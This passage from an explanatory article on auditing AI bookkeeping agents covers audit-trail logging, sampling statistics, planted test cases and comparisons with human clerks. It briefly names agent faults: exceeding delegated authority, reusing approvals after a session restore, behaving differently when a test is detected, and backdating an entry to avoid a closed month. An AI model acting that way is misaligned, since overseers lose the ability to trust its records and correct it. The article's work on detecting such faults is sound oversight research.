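- an approval used again after the session returned to an earlier state
- a restored session in which the model's server kept text that the harness had discarded
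- a second agent that exceeded the authority it had received, or used data it should not have trusted

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry, a common monitoring format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, checked by plain code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

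The log of tool calls missed untrusted content that had passed through memory, approvals reused after a restore, and text left on the server. When an agent reuses an approval after a restore, both calls look valid unless a count of the approval's uses is kept outside the session. The OpenTelemetry log wrongly flagged 42 runs because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so properly approved actions looked suspicious.

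Plain code missed ten faults. In each, the summary had lost a constraint in the rewording but kept every name and number that code could search for. A model that compared the constraints with the summary caught eight of the ten.

The links between records contributed most to finding the cause. Without them, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Without the details of approvals and server sessions, it fell to 65.0%, and without the comparisons of text before and after it was condensed, it fell to 83.3%.

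Shah and Kathrotia planted faults at the points where their design makes a record, and a log of tool calls could hardly have caught most of them. The result supports the choice of fields, but it doesn't show that a company would find 98% of its agent's real faults. The researchers say the design still needs testing on live work.

These records are small and quick to write, so neither storage nor speed is a reason to leave them out. The median time to write one was between about 12 and 82 millionths of a second, excluding any model check, and the average size was 524 bytes. Twenty records for one invoice would take up about 10 kilobytes, excluding the documents themselves.

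The design assumes that an attacker controls what the agent reads but not the harness, the model's server or the log. It doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the log. That may be reasonable for a security team, but an auditor can't assume that the company she is auditing is honest, so she still needs the outside copy of the hash. Even under these assumptions, an attacker might steer the agent to a route that the harness doesn't log, or flood the log with events.

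### What the agent saw when it wrote

Suppose the manager had written only "book this as usual", and the agent had looked up Harrow's default account in the supplier record. On 30 November the default was repairs, so the agent used that account. On 10 January a colleague changed the default to office equipment, backdated to 1 November. In March the auditor finds the entry in repairs, but the supplier record lists office equipment as the default. The agent followed the record as it stood on 30 November, but to the auditor it seems to have ignored the record.

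Most databases overwrite a value when someone corrects it, so no query language can recover the old one. *No Trace, No Claim* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a date that a database held on 1 March and somebody corrected on 10 March. A bitemporal database keeps the old value, and stores with every value the dates when it applied in the world and the dates when the database held it.

| Harrow's default account | Applies | Held in the database |
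|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Until further notice | Until 10 January |
| Repairs | Until 31 October | From 10 January |
| Office equipment | From 1 November | From 10 January |

The auditor can now check both which account should have applied on 30 November and which one the database gave the agent. The database gave the agent repairs when office equipment should have applied, so the ledger needs correcting but the agent is not at fault.

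Zhang tested AI question-answering systems on data that had been corrected, using questions about both the current and the earlier values. On three real datasets, the two systems with a full history answered 85% to 92% correctly. One was Zhang's own system, TGMS, and the other was a model writing ordinary SQL queries over the same history. Two systems that had only the latest values scored zero. A third such system, tested on one dataset, scored 15% by answering some of the questions about current values. Since plain SQL did about as well as TGMS, a company seems to need the history more than any special software. The agents in these tests only read data, so the results don't cover an agent's own writes.

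Reversing entries preserve this history in a ledger, but not in supplier lists, customer addresses or default settings. If a company can't change its database, the harness can save each tool result the agent receives. That would preserve the word "repairs" from 30 November, but the auditor could not look up anything the agent had not requested.

The audit trail should also record whether each saved reply was complete. In one of Zhang's tests, a search found 343 rows but returned only the first 100, and the model reported 100 as the total. An agent that searches for earlier Harrow invoices could make the same mistake and miss a duplicate on the second page. TGMS stores the full count and a truncation flag with each result, and carries the flag forward into any calculation that uses the result. In 15 prepared cases, TGMS caught every false total with this feature on and none with it off.

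An exact copy of the text sent to the model can leave out something that affected its output, because some servers keep the results of processing earlier text to save computing. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a session went back to an earlier state but the server kept its results for the discarded text. Those results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. The audit trail should therefore also identify the server session, or note that the model's provider doesn't disclose it.

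### Legal duties and draft standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* has the official text. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed it. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, it now starts on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI built into regulated products, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy.

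Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. It may therefore cover an agent that decides customers' credit limits, as in flashdba's story, but probably not one that only books supplier invoices.

Article 12 is also much less specific than the table at the start of this section. It requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Its third paragraph, reproduced in *Article 12 Record Keeping*, lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, interprets the article to mean that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply where people and AI share the work, because they leave out delegation and human oversight. The Article 12 duty does not apply yet.

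The Act requires companies to keep these logs for at least six months, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out. An auditor who examines January's entries in spring of the next year would need the logs to be kept for more than a year.

The American rules on electronic records in drug research are older and more exact about changes. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, such as clinical trial data. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record the date and time of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. These requirements cover the last row of the table well, but the section was written for human operators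 and doesn't mention a model's version or the documents an agent read.

No agreed standard yet covers the whole table. The documents by Sharif, by B, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit such a draft, and each version expires after six months. Sharif's expires on 19 February 2027 and still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty. Another draft, the IETF's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), had an expiry date of 24 November 2026.

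In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject, a usual step towards forming a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, according to the history of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. B's draft, published in August, still refers to the group as proposed. If a vendor says its logs follow one of these drafts, the auditor should ask which version and then check the fields herself.

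## How many records to check

An auditor can reconstruct any entry from a good audit trail, but she rarely has time to reconstruct them all. The number she has to read depends on how much of the comparison a program can do.

### When a person has to read the evidence

If the company stored every authorisation as fields, a program can compare 10,000 entries as easily as 59, and checking only a sample would add uncertainty for no benefit. A person has to read the evidence when the manager wrote only "book this as usual", when the amount appears only in a poor scan, or when it is unclear whether the approver was entitled to approve. Someone should also compare a sample of the stored fields with the original messages, because the program's check relies on those fields being correct.

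At ten minutes an entry, reading the evidence for 10,000 entries would take about 1,670 hours, so the auditor reads some of them and draws a conclusion about the rest. She should first check every entry that is too important to leave to chance, then sample the remainder. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, gives the example of items that could each contain an error as large as the total she is willing to tolerate. For an invoice agent, the entries to check in full might be invoices above £50,000 and changes to suppliers' bank details.

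### How many correct records rule out an error rate

Suppose a share p of the entries is wrong and the auditor picks n entries at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants a sample large enough that an agent with an error rate of p would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

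n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so she needs 59 entries.

| Error rate to rule out | Entries to check, if all are right | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers. The PCAOB's example uses 60 items for a 5% rate. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies, sets a slightly lower minimum of 58 items for 95% confidence, and a minimum of 45 for 90% confidence. For 58 items, the formula gives an error rate of 5.1%.

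A clean sample of 59 is weak evidence that an agent is accurate. If 2% of its entries are wrong, the sample will still be clean 30% of the time, and a month of 10,000 entries will contain 200 errors. The 5% limit also holds only if the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she overlooks one in five, 59 apparently correct entries rule out only error rates above about 6.2%.

The size of the ledger hardly matters unless it is very small. To rule out a 5% error rate, an auditor needs to check 59 entries in a ledger of 10,000 and 45 in a ledger of 100.

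### When the sample contains an error

With one error in 59 entries, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 7.8%. If she expects an occasional error, she should plan a larger sample from the start. With no more than one error in 93 entries, she can also rule out a 5% rate.

A reviewer who finds one error in 59 records can't check another 34 and then judge all 93 as if she had planned to check that many from the start, because the extension gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. At a true error rate of 5%, the agent passes the first sample 4.8% of the time and passes after the extension another 2.6%, so the risk of wrongly accepting it is about 7.5%. For this reason, GAO forbids auditors to judge an extended sample by the ordinary tables.

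When the evidence for a sampled item is missing, GAO tells auditors to look for other evidence and, if they find none, to count the item as an error. If nobody can find the message that authorised entry 612, replacing it with a better-documented entry would make the agent look more reliable than it is. The auditor can report how many errors come from missing messages, since those may be the company's fault.

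### Sampling pounds instead of entries

The samples described so far give a £180 telephone bill the same chance of selection as a £15,000 van. That suits an auditor who wants to estimate what share of entries is wrong. To estimate the total error in pounds, she can use monetary unit sampling, which treats each pound in the ledger as a separate item. She then checks every entry that contains a selected pound.

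Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed the method with Frederick Stephan of Princeton and presented it in 1963, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a National Academies Press report. Most entries in a ledger are right, so a sample often contains no errors. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor had proved the whole ledger correct.

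Suppose the agent's entries for the year total £2,000,000, and the company can tolerate errors of up to £40,000. At 95% confidence with no errors expected, the sample size is

3 × £2,000,000 ÷ £40,000 = 150

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, as before. If £40,000 of the £2,000,000 is wrong, 2% of the pounds are wrong, and the chance of selecting 150 pounds without including a wrong one is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%.

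To choose the pounds, the auditor divides £2,000,000 by 150, which gives an interval of £13,333. She picks a random starting point within the first interval, say £5,000, and takes every 13,333rd pound after it. The table shows the start of the ledger.

| Entry | Amount | Pounds it contains | Selected pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow, equipment | £4,800 | 1 to 4,800 | |
| Calder, printing | £1,250 | 4,801 to 6,050 | 5,000 |
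| Denby, cleaning | £360 | 6,051 to 6,410 | |
| Orton, telephone | £180 | 6,411 to 6,590 | |
| Delivery van | £15,000 | 6,591 to 21,590 | 18,333 |

She checks the Calder and van entries in full. The van entry was certain to be included because it is larger than the interval. Harrow's entry had a 36% chance of being included, and Denby's had less than 3%.

If all the selected entries are right, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the ledger is overstated by less than £40,000. Suppose instead that Calder's invoice was for only £1,000, so £250 of the recorded £1,250, or 20%, is wrong. The entry represents a whole interval of £13,333, so GAO's method projects an overstatement of 20% of that, or £2,667. The upper limit rises to about £45,000, which is more than the company can tolerate. A sample of 150 is therefore large enough only if it contains no errors, and an auditor who expects some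 should select more pounds.

The method is poor at finding entries that are too small. If the agent misreads Harrow's £4,800 as £480, the chance of selecting the entry falls from 36% to 3.6%. This is a serious weakness for supplier invoices. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* cites a 1985 study by Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas, who found that errors in accounts payable and purchases tended to be understatements. An auditor can look for understatements by sampling supplier statements instead of ledger entries, because Harrow's statement would show the full £4,800.

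Monetary unit sampling also never selects an item with no amount, such as a change to Harrow's bank details, even though that change could divert every future payment.

### Omissions need a different sample

No sample of recorded entries can reveal an omission, because a missing entry can't be selected. The PCAOB tells auditors to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, to find purchases missing from the ledger, they can look at payments the company made later.

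To check whether an agent has omitted records, the best source is usually the list of authorisations. The auditor picks 59 at random and looks for each one in the ledger. If she finds them all, she can rule out an omission rate of 5% among authorised invoices. She also needs a separate sample of ledger entries to trace back to authorisations.

The auditor must sample from a source that does not depend on the agent. If she samples only the emails the agent labelled as invoices, she will miss the invoices it labelled as advertising. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) deals with a similar problem in systems that select relevant items from a large collection. Missed items can be found only among those the system excluded, so people should focus their checks there.

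A low error rate among discarded emails can still mean that the agent missed a substantial share of the invoices. Suppose the agent recorded 500 invoices and set aside 3,000 emails as needing no entry. The auditor reads 299 of the 3,000 and finds no invoices, which rules out an error rate of 1%. But 1% of 3,000 emails would be 30 missed invoices, nearly 6% of the 530 the company would have received.

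### Errors that share a cause

An agent may make the same mistake on every invoice with a particular layout. Suppose it posted 10,000 entries from 200 suppliers, each with its own invoice template, and misread one template. All 40 entries from that supplier would be wrong.

| Sample | Chance of including at least one of the 40 |
|---|---|
| 59 entries at random | 21% |
| 200 entries at random | 55% |
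| One entry from each of the 200 templates | 100% |

The sample of 59 usually misses the fault because only 0.4% of the entries are wrong, and 59 correct entries rule out only much higher error rates. Taking one entry from each template is a form of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the entries into groups and samples each group. This method is certain to find the fault only because every entry from the faulty template is wrong. If the agent misread half of them, checking one would reveal the fault half the time.

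To get an error rate from these 200 results, the auditor has to estimate the errors in each group separately and add them up. Simple division can be badly wrong. One wrong entry in 200 would give 0.5%, but if the faulty template belonged to a supplier with 2,000 invoices, 20% of the ledger would be wrong.

Once she finds a faulty template, she should check every entry that used it. The company may want to leave the error out of its estimate for the rest of the ledger, arguing that it affected only one supplier. GAO permits this only with highly persuasive evidence that the error is unrepresentative, and requires a test for the same kind of error elsewhere. If the agent confused the invoice total with the balance brought forward, for example, it may have done the same on other suppliers' templates.

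A random sample of finished records is still valid when errors share a cause. By the end of the month the 10,000 entries no longer change, and p is the share of them that is wrong. The probability in the formula comes from the auditor's random choice, so the formula works whether the errors are scattered or all come from one template. She does have to choose the entries individually, because fifty-nine consecutive entries from one afternoon might come from only a few suppliers.

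Last month's result does not carry over to a new model, prompt or template, because errors can share a cause. If the company changes the agent's instructions on 1 December, a single fault in the new wording could affect hundreds of entries, none of which would be in November's sample.

Under a comparable GAO rule, auditors may treat an organisation's offices as one population if they all operate under the same system of controls, but must sample them separately if they conclude that the offices are separate populations. An auditor can apply this rule to versions of an agent. Suppose the vendor replaces the model in the middle of November, and the error rate rises from zero in the first 5,000 entries to 8% in the second 5,000. The rate for the whole month is 4%, so an auditor could correctly report that it was below 5%, even though the rate at the start of December would be 8%. A separate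 sample of 59 entries from the new version would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time.

### Using a model's predictions to guide the sample

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance has to guess how many errors she will find. She may also have a model that predicts which entries are wrong, but she doesn't know how accurate it is on this company's books. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems.

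The idea is adapted from elections, where officials check paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the announced result is strong enough. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that in both votes and accounts, most errors are zero or small but a few can be large.

The auditor wants to estimate m*, the fraction of the ledger's total value that is misstated:

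m* = Σ π(i) f(i)

Here π(i) is entry i's share of the total value, and f(i) is the fraction of its recorded amount that is wrong. A risk-limiting financial audit produces a range for m* that is no wider than a chosen limit, such as 5 percentage points, and contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The auditor checks one entry at a time, usually giving larger entries a greater chance of selection, and recalculates the range after each until it is narrow enough. Unlike the extended sample of 93, this doesn't increase the risk of error, because she calculates the ranges so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain m*. Statisticians call such a series of ranges a confidence sequence.

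The calculation works like a series of bets. For each possible value m, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that m is wrong. After check number t, his money is

Wₜ(m) = Wₜ₋₁(m) × (1 + λₜ(Zₜ − μₜ))

Z is the error in the entry just checked, adjusted for that entry's size and its chance of selection. μ is the expected value of Z if m is correct, and λ sets the size and direction of the bet. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor therefore discards any value of m against which the gambler has reached £20, and the remaining values form the range.

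Suppose m is 5% and the gambler stakes as much as he can on the entries being right. Each correct entry multiplies his money by about 1/0.95, so after 59 in a row he has just over £20. The zero-error formula also gives 59 entries. But a single completely wrong entry would cost him everything, so the researchers use more cautious bets that leave him with some money after an error.

Shekhar and colleagues use the model's predictions in two ways. If the auditor knows that the predictions are accurate to within, say, 10%, she can select entries in proportion to their value multiplied by their predicted error. If she doesn't know this, she keeps selecting by value and uses the predictions only to correct for chance in the selection. For example, if she happens to pick entries with unusually high predicted error, the method can adjust the estimate downwards. The weight given to the predictions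 depends on how well they have matched her own findings so far. If the predictions turn out to be useless, they save her no work, but the guarantee still holds.

In simulated ledgers, selecting entries by value required fewer checks than giving every entry an equal chance of selection. The basic equal-chance version had to check every entry to reach a range 5 points wide. Predictions that closely matched the true errors reduced the number of checks further, but the researchers generated these predictions artificially, so the savings with a real model are uncertain. PricewaterhouseCoopers helped to fund the work.

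The method also assumes that an error can't exceed the recorded amount. An entry of £480 for a £4,800 invoice is wrong by nine times its recorded amount, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee doesn't cover omissions either, because they aren't in the ledger.

Later work uses similar methods to check labels in datasets. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) chooses which records to verify by predicting how a person would correct each label. This method typically reached the target precision with substantially fewer checks than its competitors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares several alternatives, including one that mixes selection by the model's uncertainty with random selection, in case the model's predictions are poor. An auditor should keep some random selection for the same reason, so that every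 entry the model rates as safe still has a chance of being checked.

### Planted test entries

A company can also plant cases with known answers. It can test the agent by sending it prepared invoices, or test a reviewer or checking model by adding wrong entries to the list they receive.

Prepared invoices are most useful for rare situations. If one invoice in 1,000 contains a false notice of new bank details, a random sample of 59 has a 6% chance of including one. The company could instead prepare 59 different invoices with such notices. If the agent handles all of them correctly, a failure rate of 5% on invoices like these is unlikely. Sending the same invoice 59 times would show only whether the agent handles that invoice consistently.

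These tests can't measure the agent's error rate in ordinary work, because the company decides how many difficult invoices to include. They also can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody thought to test for. The prepared invoices should look like real ones, since a model that detects a test may behave differently.

The company can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting wrong entries in the checker's list. Suppose it plants 50 and the checker finds 45, or 90%. If the checker also finds 18 real errors, the best estimate of the total number of real errors is 18 ÷ 0.9, or 20. With only 50 planted entries, the checker's true detection rate could be from about 78% to 97%, so there could be between about 19 and 23 real errors.

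This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the agent's real ones. The company can make the test more realistic by reusing errors that auditors found in earlier random samples, although these may also be easier to find than the errors auditors missed.

The company should run planted cases in a copy of the ledger where possible, because the payments system might otherwise pay a false invoice. The auditor should keep the list of planted cases where neither the agent nor the checker can read it, and should remove the planted cases before calculating the error rate for real entries.

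## How auditing an agent differs from auditing a human clerk

Companies use controls such as approval, sampling and review by a colleague to prevent errors or find them afterwards. These controls date from when people kept the books. A company that replaces a clerk with an agent could keep its controls unchanged. The argument for doing so rests on six premises about clerks, each of which supports a familiar control.

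| Premise about clerks | Control that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Their errors are scattered | Correcting the errors in a sample and leaving the rest |
| A second person errs independently | Review by a colleague |
| They fear sanctions | Written rules and the threat of dismissal |
| They can answer questions | Asking the clerk about an odd entry |
| They work slowly enough for someone to keep up | Approval of every entry |
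| They behave much the same from month to month | Relying on an earlier test |

Some of these premises are only roughly true of people, so a fair comparison has to start with how well people do the job.

### How accurate people are

Medical researchers have measured errors in human data entry for decades. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled their error rates.

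| Method | Values wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two people type the same form and a third resolves differences (double entry) | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |
| One person types from a form (single entry) | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Software reads a scanned form | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| Someone finds the values in a patient's medical records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |

People make errors more than 20 times as often when finding values in medical records as when typing them from a form, probably because they have to search and interpret. An invoice agent does both kinds of work, since it copies Harrow's £4,000 and decides what "book this as usual" means. Extracting data from journal articles seems even harder. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* cites an estimated error rate of about 30% when one person does it, regardless of experience, though that figure includes any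 small discrepancy.

These rates are rough. Garza and colleagues point out that different rules for counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Most of the papers reported a single rate without comparing methods, and researchers with low error rates are more likely to publish them.

In *Preventing human error* (2011), Barchard and Pace randomly assigned 195 students to single entry, double entry or visual checking, and each student entered 30 sheets of data. In double entry, students entered the data twice and software flagged any differences. In visual checking, they compared their entries with the paper sheets by eye. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry, which had no check.

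A manager who compares the agent's draft with the invoice by eye is doing a visual check. She may be more careful than a student, and the advantage of double entry may be smaller in practice. In Garza's pooled figures, single entry had only twice as many errors as double entry.

It would be a mistake to set the 0.29% for single entry against the 45% of bundles in which the best model in *FinBalance* produced a wrong balance sheet. The first figure counts values and the second counts whole sets of books. Suppose a clerk gets 0.29% of values wrong, independently of one another, and each invoice entry has nine values. Then

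chance of an error in one entry = 1 − 0.9971⁹ ≈ 2.6%

chance of an error in a bundle of 23 entries = 1 − 0.9971²⁰⁷ ≈ 45%

The match with the model's 45% is a coincidence and doesn't make the clerk and the model equally accurate. Many of the clerk's errors, such as a wrong date, would leave the balance sheet unchanged. The typists also copied values from forms, while the model had to work out the entries from a pile of documents. A fair test would give clerks and agents the same invoices and the same access to the ledger, and count their errors by the same rule. Digits' comparison with outsourced accountants is closer to a fair test, but Digits sells a competing product.

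### Checking trial data against the source

The nearest human precedent for checking stored records against their sources is source data verification in clinical trials, in which a monitor compares the values in the trial's database with the patients' medical records.

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed studies in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. In the median study, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data, while all data-cleaning methods together corrected 3.7%. The analysis came from TransCelerate, a group of drug companies that promotes a cheaper form of monitoring.

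*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a COVID-19 trial that ran without verification, which a funder demanded afterwards. Monitors checked 340,532 values and changed 0.36% of them. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or $4,862 per error, but altered no conclusion about any drug. The hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check, so the sample was not random.

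*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which monitors checked the important data for all 533 patients. They found 29 deaths missing from the original data and 13 wrong dates of death. The main result, a comparison of survival under two treatments, hardly changed. But the odds ratio between the treatments for tumour response, which doctors judge from scans, fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the original and checked data included different scans. The monitors also failed to flag four ineligible patients whom the original process had identified.

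Both trials suggest that checking everything is poor value when the aim is to compare treatments. But this holds only if errors are scattered about equally across the treatment groups. An agent that misread the forms from one group would bias the result even if its overall error rate were low.

Even scattered errors matter in a ledger. If a company overpays one supplier and underpays another by the same amount, its total spending is right but both suppliers have received the wrong amount. An auditor who checks individual authorisations therefore can't let errors cancel out.

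The trials also show that a human check is an imperfect standard. In *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) looked for studies of how accurate verification is and found no absolute measure. Monitors had long assumed that data were correct once someone had compared them with the source. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which human inspectors missed between 16.4% and 30% of errors.

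### Errors that spread

People's errors are less scattered than the first premise suggests. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that double entry found 46,190 errors at four research sites, 99% of them at just two sites. One of those two sites averaged about 15 errors per participant, but more than half of its participants had none, and the other 659 averaged about 35. Separate typing slips would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so many of the errors probably shared a cause.

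A single misunderstanding can cause more errors when an agent enters the data than when a clerk does. If a clerk misunderstands the rule for equipment, the mistake affects only the invoices he handles, and other clerks may apply the rule correctly. If the same misunderstanding is in the agent's instructions, it can affect every office that uses the agent. Correcting only the errors found in a sample would then leave most of them in the ledger.

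Two clerks' errors may be only partly independent. If the same bookkeeper trained them, both may wrongly post an equipment purchase to repairs. But they will rarely mistype the same digit, so having both enter the same data works well for catching copying errors. Running one agent twice gives less protection, because a model that misreads a layout once is likely to misread it again. Different models often make the same errors too.

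A company can still use the principle of double entry by having an accountant choose the account before seeing the agent's entry. This takes longer than glancing at a draft, but it avoids the weakness that Barchard and Pace found in visual checks.

### Fear of sanctions and the chance to ask

A clerk who invents an invoice risks dismissal and prosecution. This threat deters fraud better than it prevents slips, which are accidental. An agent has no job to lose, so the threat of dismissal can't make it follow a rule. It also has no debts or family ties to suppliers that could motivate fraud. The people around it may have these motives, and sanctions can still deter them. An auditor worried about fraud should therefore find out who can change the agent's instructions and who can send it documents.

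flashdba argues that an auditor can ask a person to explain a questionable change but can't do the same with an agent. This loss could be serious because walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, include asking staff what the procedures require at each important point. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's internal controls, says that walkthroughs are often the most effective way to see where errors could arise.

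But auditors have never relied much on answers alone. *AS 2201* ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking is not enough by itself to show that a control works. A clerk may not remember in March why he chose an account in November, and may give a reason that only sounds right.

An agent will also answer if asked why it chose repairs. But unless the company has saved the session and supplied it again, the model generates its answer with no record of the original job. Even with the saved session, the agent is explaining a log, much as an outsider would. The auditor can use the answer to decide where to look, but not as evidence of why the agent made that choice.

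When an agent replaces a clerk, the auditor mainly loses information the clerk might have volunteered. For example, a clerk asked about one invoice may mention that the office has posted all of that supplier's invoices to repairs since the old bookkeeper's time. The auditor can get some of this information from the people who write the agent's instructions and those who correct its drafts.

### Approving at the agent's speed

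A clerk who misunderstands a rule may post forty invoices before anyone notices the next day. flashdba points out that an agent can commit hundreds of entries before any of them appear on a monitoring dashboard. The company can slow the agent down by holding its entries as drafts, or by releasing them in small batches and checking a sample of each batch before releasing the next.

If a manager has to approve every draft, her review becomes the source of delay. With 10,000 drafts a month and 40 hours to review them, she has about 14 seconds for each. If 2% are wrong, she sees 49 correct drafts for every wrong one, which gives her little reason to keep reading carefully. At the miss rates Garza and colleagues cite, she would overlook between 33 and 60 of the 200 errors. Those rates come from other kinds of inspection, and a hurried manager could miss more.

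Users of agents already complain about having to supervise them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to list 23 ways an agent can depart from what its user expected. One user described watching most of the agent's actions and spending several times longer than the job would have taken by hand. The researchers then showed 73 experienced users scenarios of such failures. The failures that these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than users who had not.

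These are opinions about scenarios, not tests of what people detect, and much of the material comes from programmers. If the same holds in accounting, reviewers should practise on real examples from their own ledger, because a manager who has never seen an agent change an entry's date to avoid a closed month may not think to check the date.

None of these studies measured how often managers approve an agent's entries without reading them. The Medius survey found that many teams often act on AI recommendations without human review, but it doesn't show whether habit is the reason. An auditor can look for this habit in her own company's records. She can check how many drafts the manager changed and how long the manager took between opening and approving each one, since a manager who approves 60 drafts in two minutes has not read them.

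Approvals that took longer still need testing, and the strongest test is to review a sample of the same drafts again. A month without errors in the ledger does not show that the approvals work, since the agent may have made no errors for the manager to catch. *AS 2201* makes the same point about controls in general.

The reviewer also needs enough information to disagree. In CFO Upside, Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino says that the reviewer must understand the calculation and have access to the data behind it, and that the company must document the review. Giving the reviewer fewer drafts to check would help. If plain code can clear 9,500 of the 10,000 drafts against stored authorisations, the manager has nearly five minutes for each of the other 500.

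### Manual and automated controls

The last premise, stable behaviour, determines how often the auditor has to repeat her tests. A manager who compares invoices with orders may do it well on Monday and skip it on Friday, so an auditor tests this manual control on several occasions. Software that rejects an entry with unequal columns does so every time, so an auditor can test this automated control once for each relevant kind of input, then concentrate on whether anyone has changed it.

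*AS 2201* generally expects automated controls to carry less risk, provided that the company's general IT controls are effective. It also permits benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years she may rely on that result without repeating the test if two conditions hold:

- the controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and she continues to test them
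- she verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline

The auditor must set a new baseline from time to time, because even a fixed program can go wrong when its surroundings change. The standard's examples are an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates, and a control designed for positive amounts that fails when credits appear.

Conventional software can be very consistent. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a program extracted figures from 100 lung-function tests with fully reproducible results. Manual double entry produced six errors in 1,100 values, including two wrong patient record numbers and two wrong dates.

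A language-model agent belongs in neither class.

| | Person | Fixed program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input gives the same result | Not always | Yes | Not always |
| One fault can affect every similar entry | Mostly within one person's work | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor can verify that nothing has changed | No | Usually | Only in part |
| Suitable test | Sample of occasions | Baseline, then checks for changes | Samples from each version, plus repeated runs |

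An AI agent can be inconsistent, like a human clerk, and can also repeat a mistake across many entries, like a program. Benchmarking is unsuitable for testing how it chooses an account or reads a message. *AS 2201* recommends benchmarking for controls that the auditor can match to a defined program, that rarely change and that have reliable records of when the company put each version into use. It describes the method as especially suitable for purchased software whose source code customers can't change. But locking an agent's code would not keep its behaviour constant, because that also depends on the vendor's model, the company's instructions, saved notes and past entries. Even if all of these stayed the same, a correct result would not guarantee that the next one was correct.

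Unlike the agent itself, the plain code around it is an ordinary automated control that the auditor can benchmark. Such code might reject payments above £10,000 or compare an entry with the approved fields. A company can therefore make its agent cheaper to audit by moving firm rules out of the agent's instructions and into code.

People are not perfectly consistent either. *Data Reliability in Retrospective Chart Review Studies* describes research sites that extracted data from the records of 42 patients twice. The two versions matched completely for only 21% of patients, and for 67% of patients, between 10% and 39% of the data differed. However, a company usually knows when it has replaced a clerk, and *AS 2201* lists a change of key staff as a reason for closer testing. Changing an agent's model is like replacing every clerk at once, and the company may not be told about it.

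When an outside firm provides part of the accounting system, auditors often rely on a report by that firm's auditor. *AS 2201* tells them to ask what has changed since the period the report covers. If a vendor runs the agent, a report on tests that ended in June is weak evidence about a model the vendor introduced in September.

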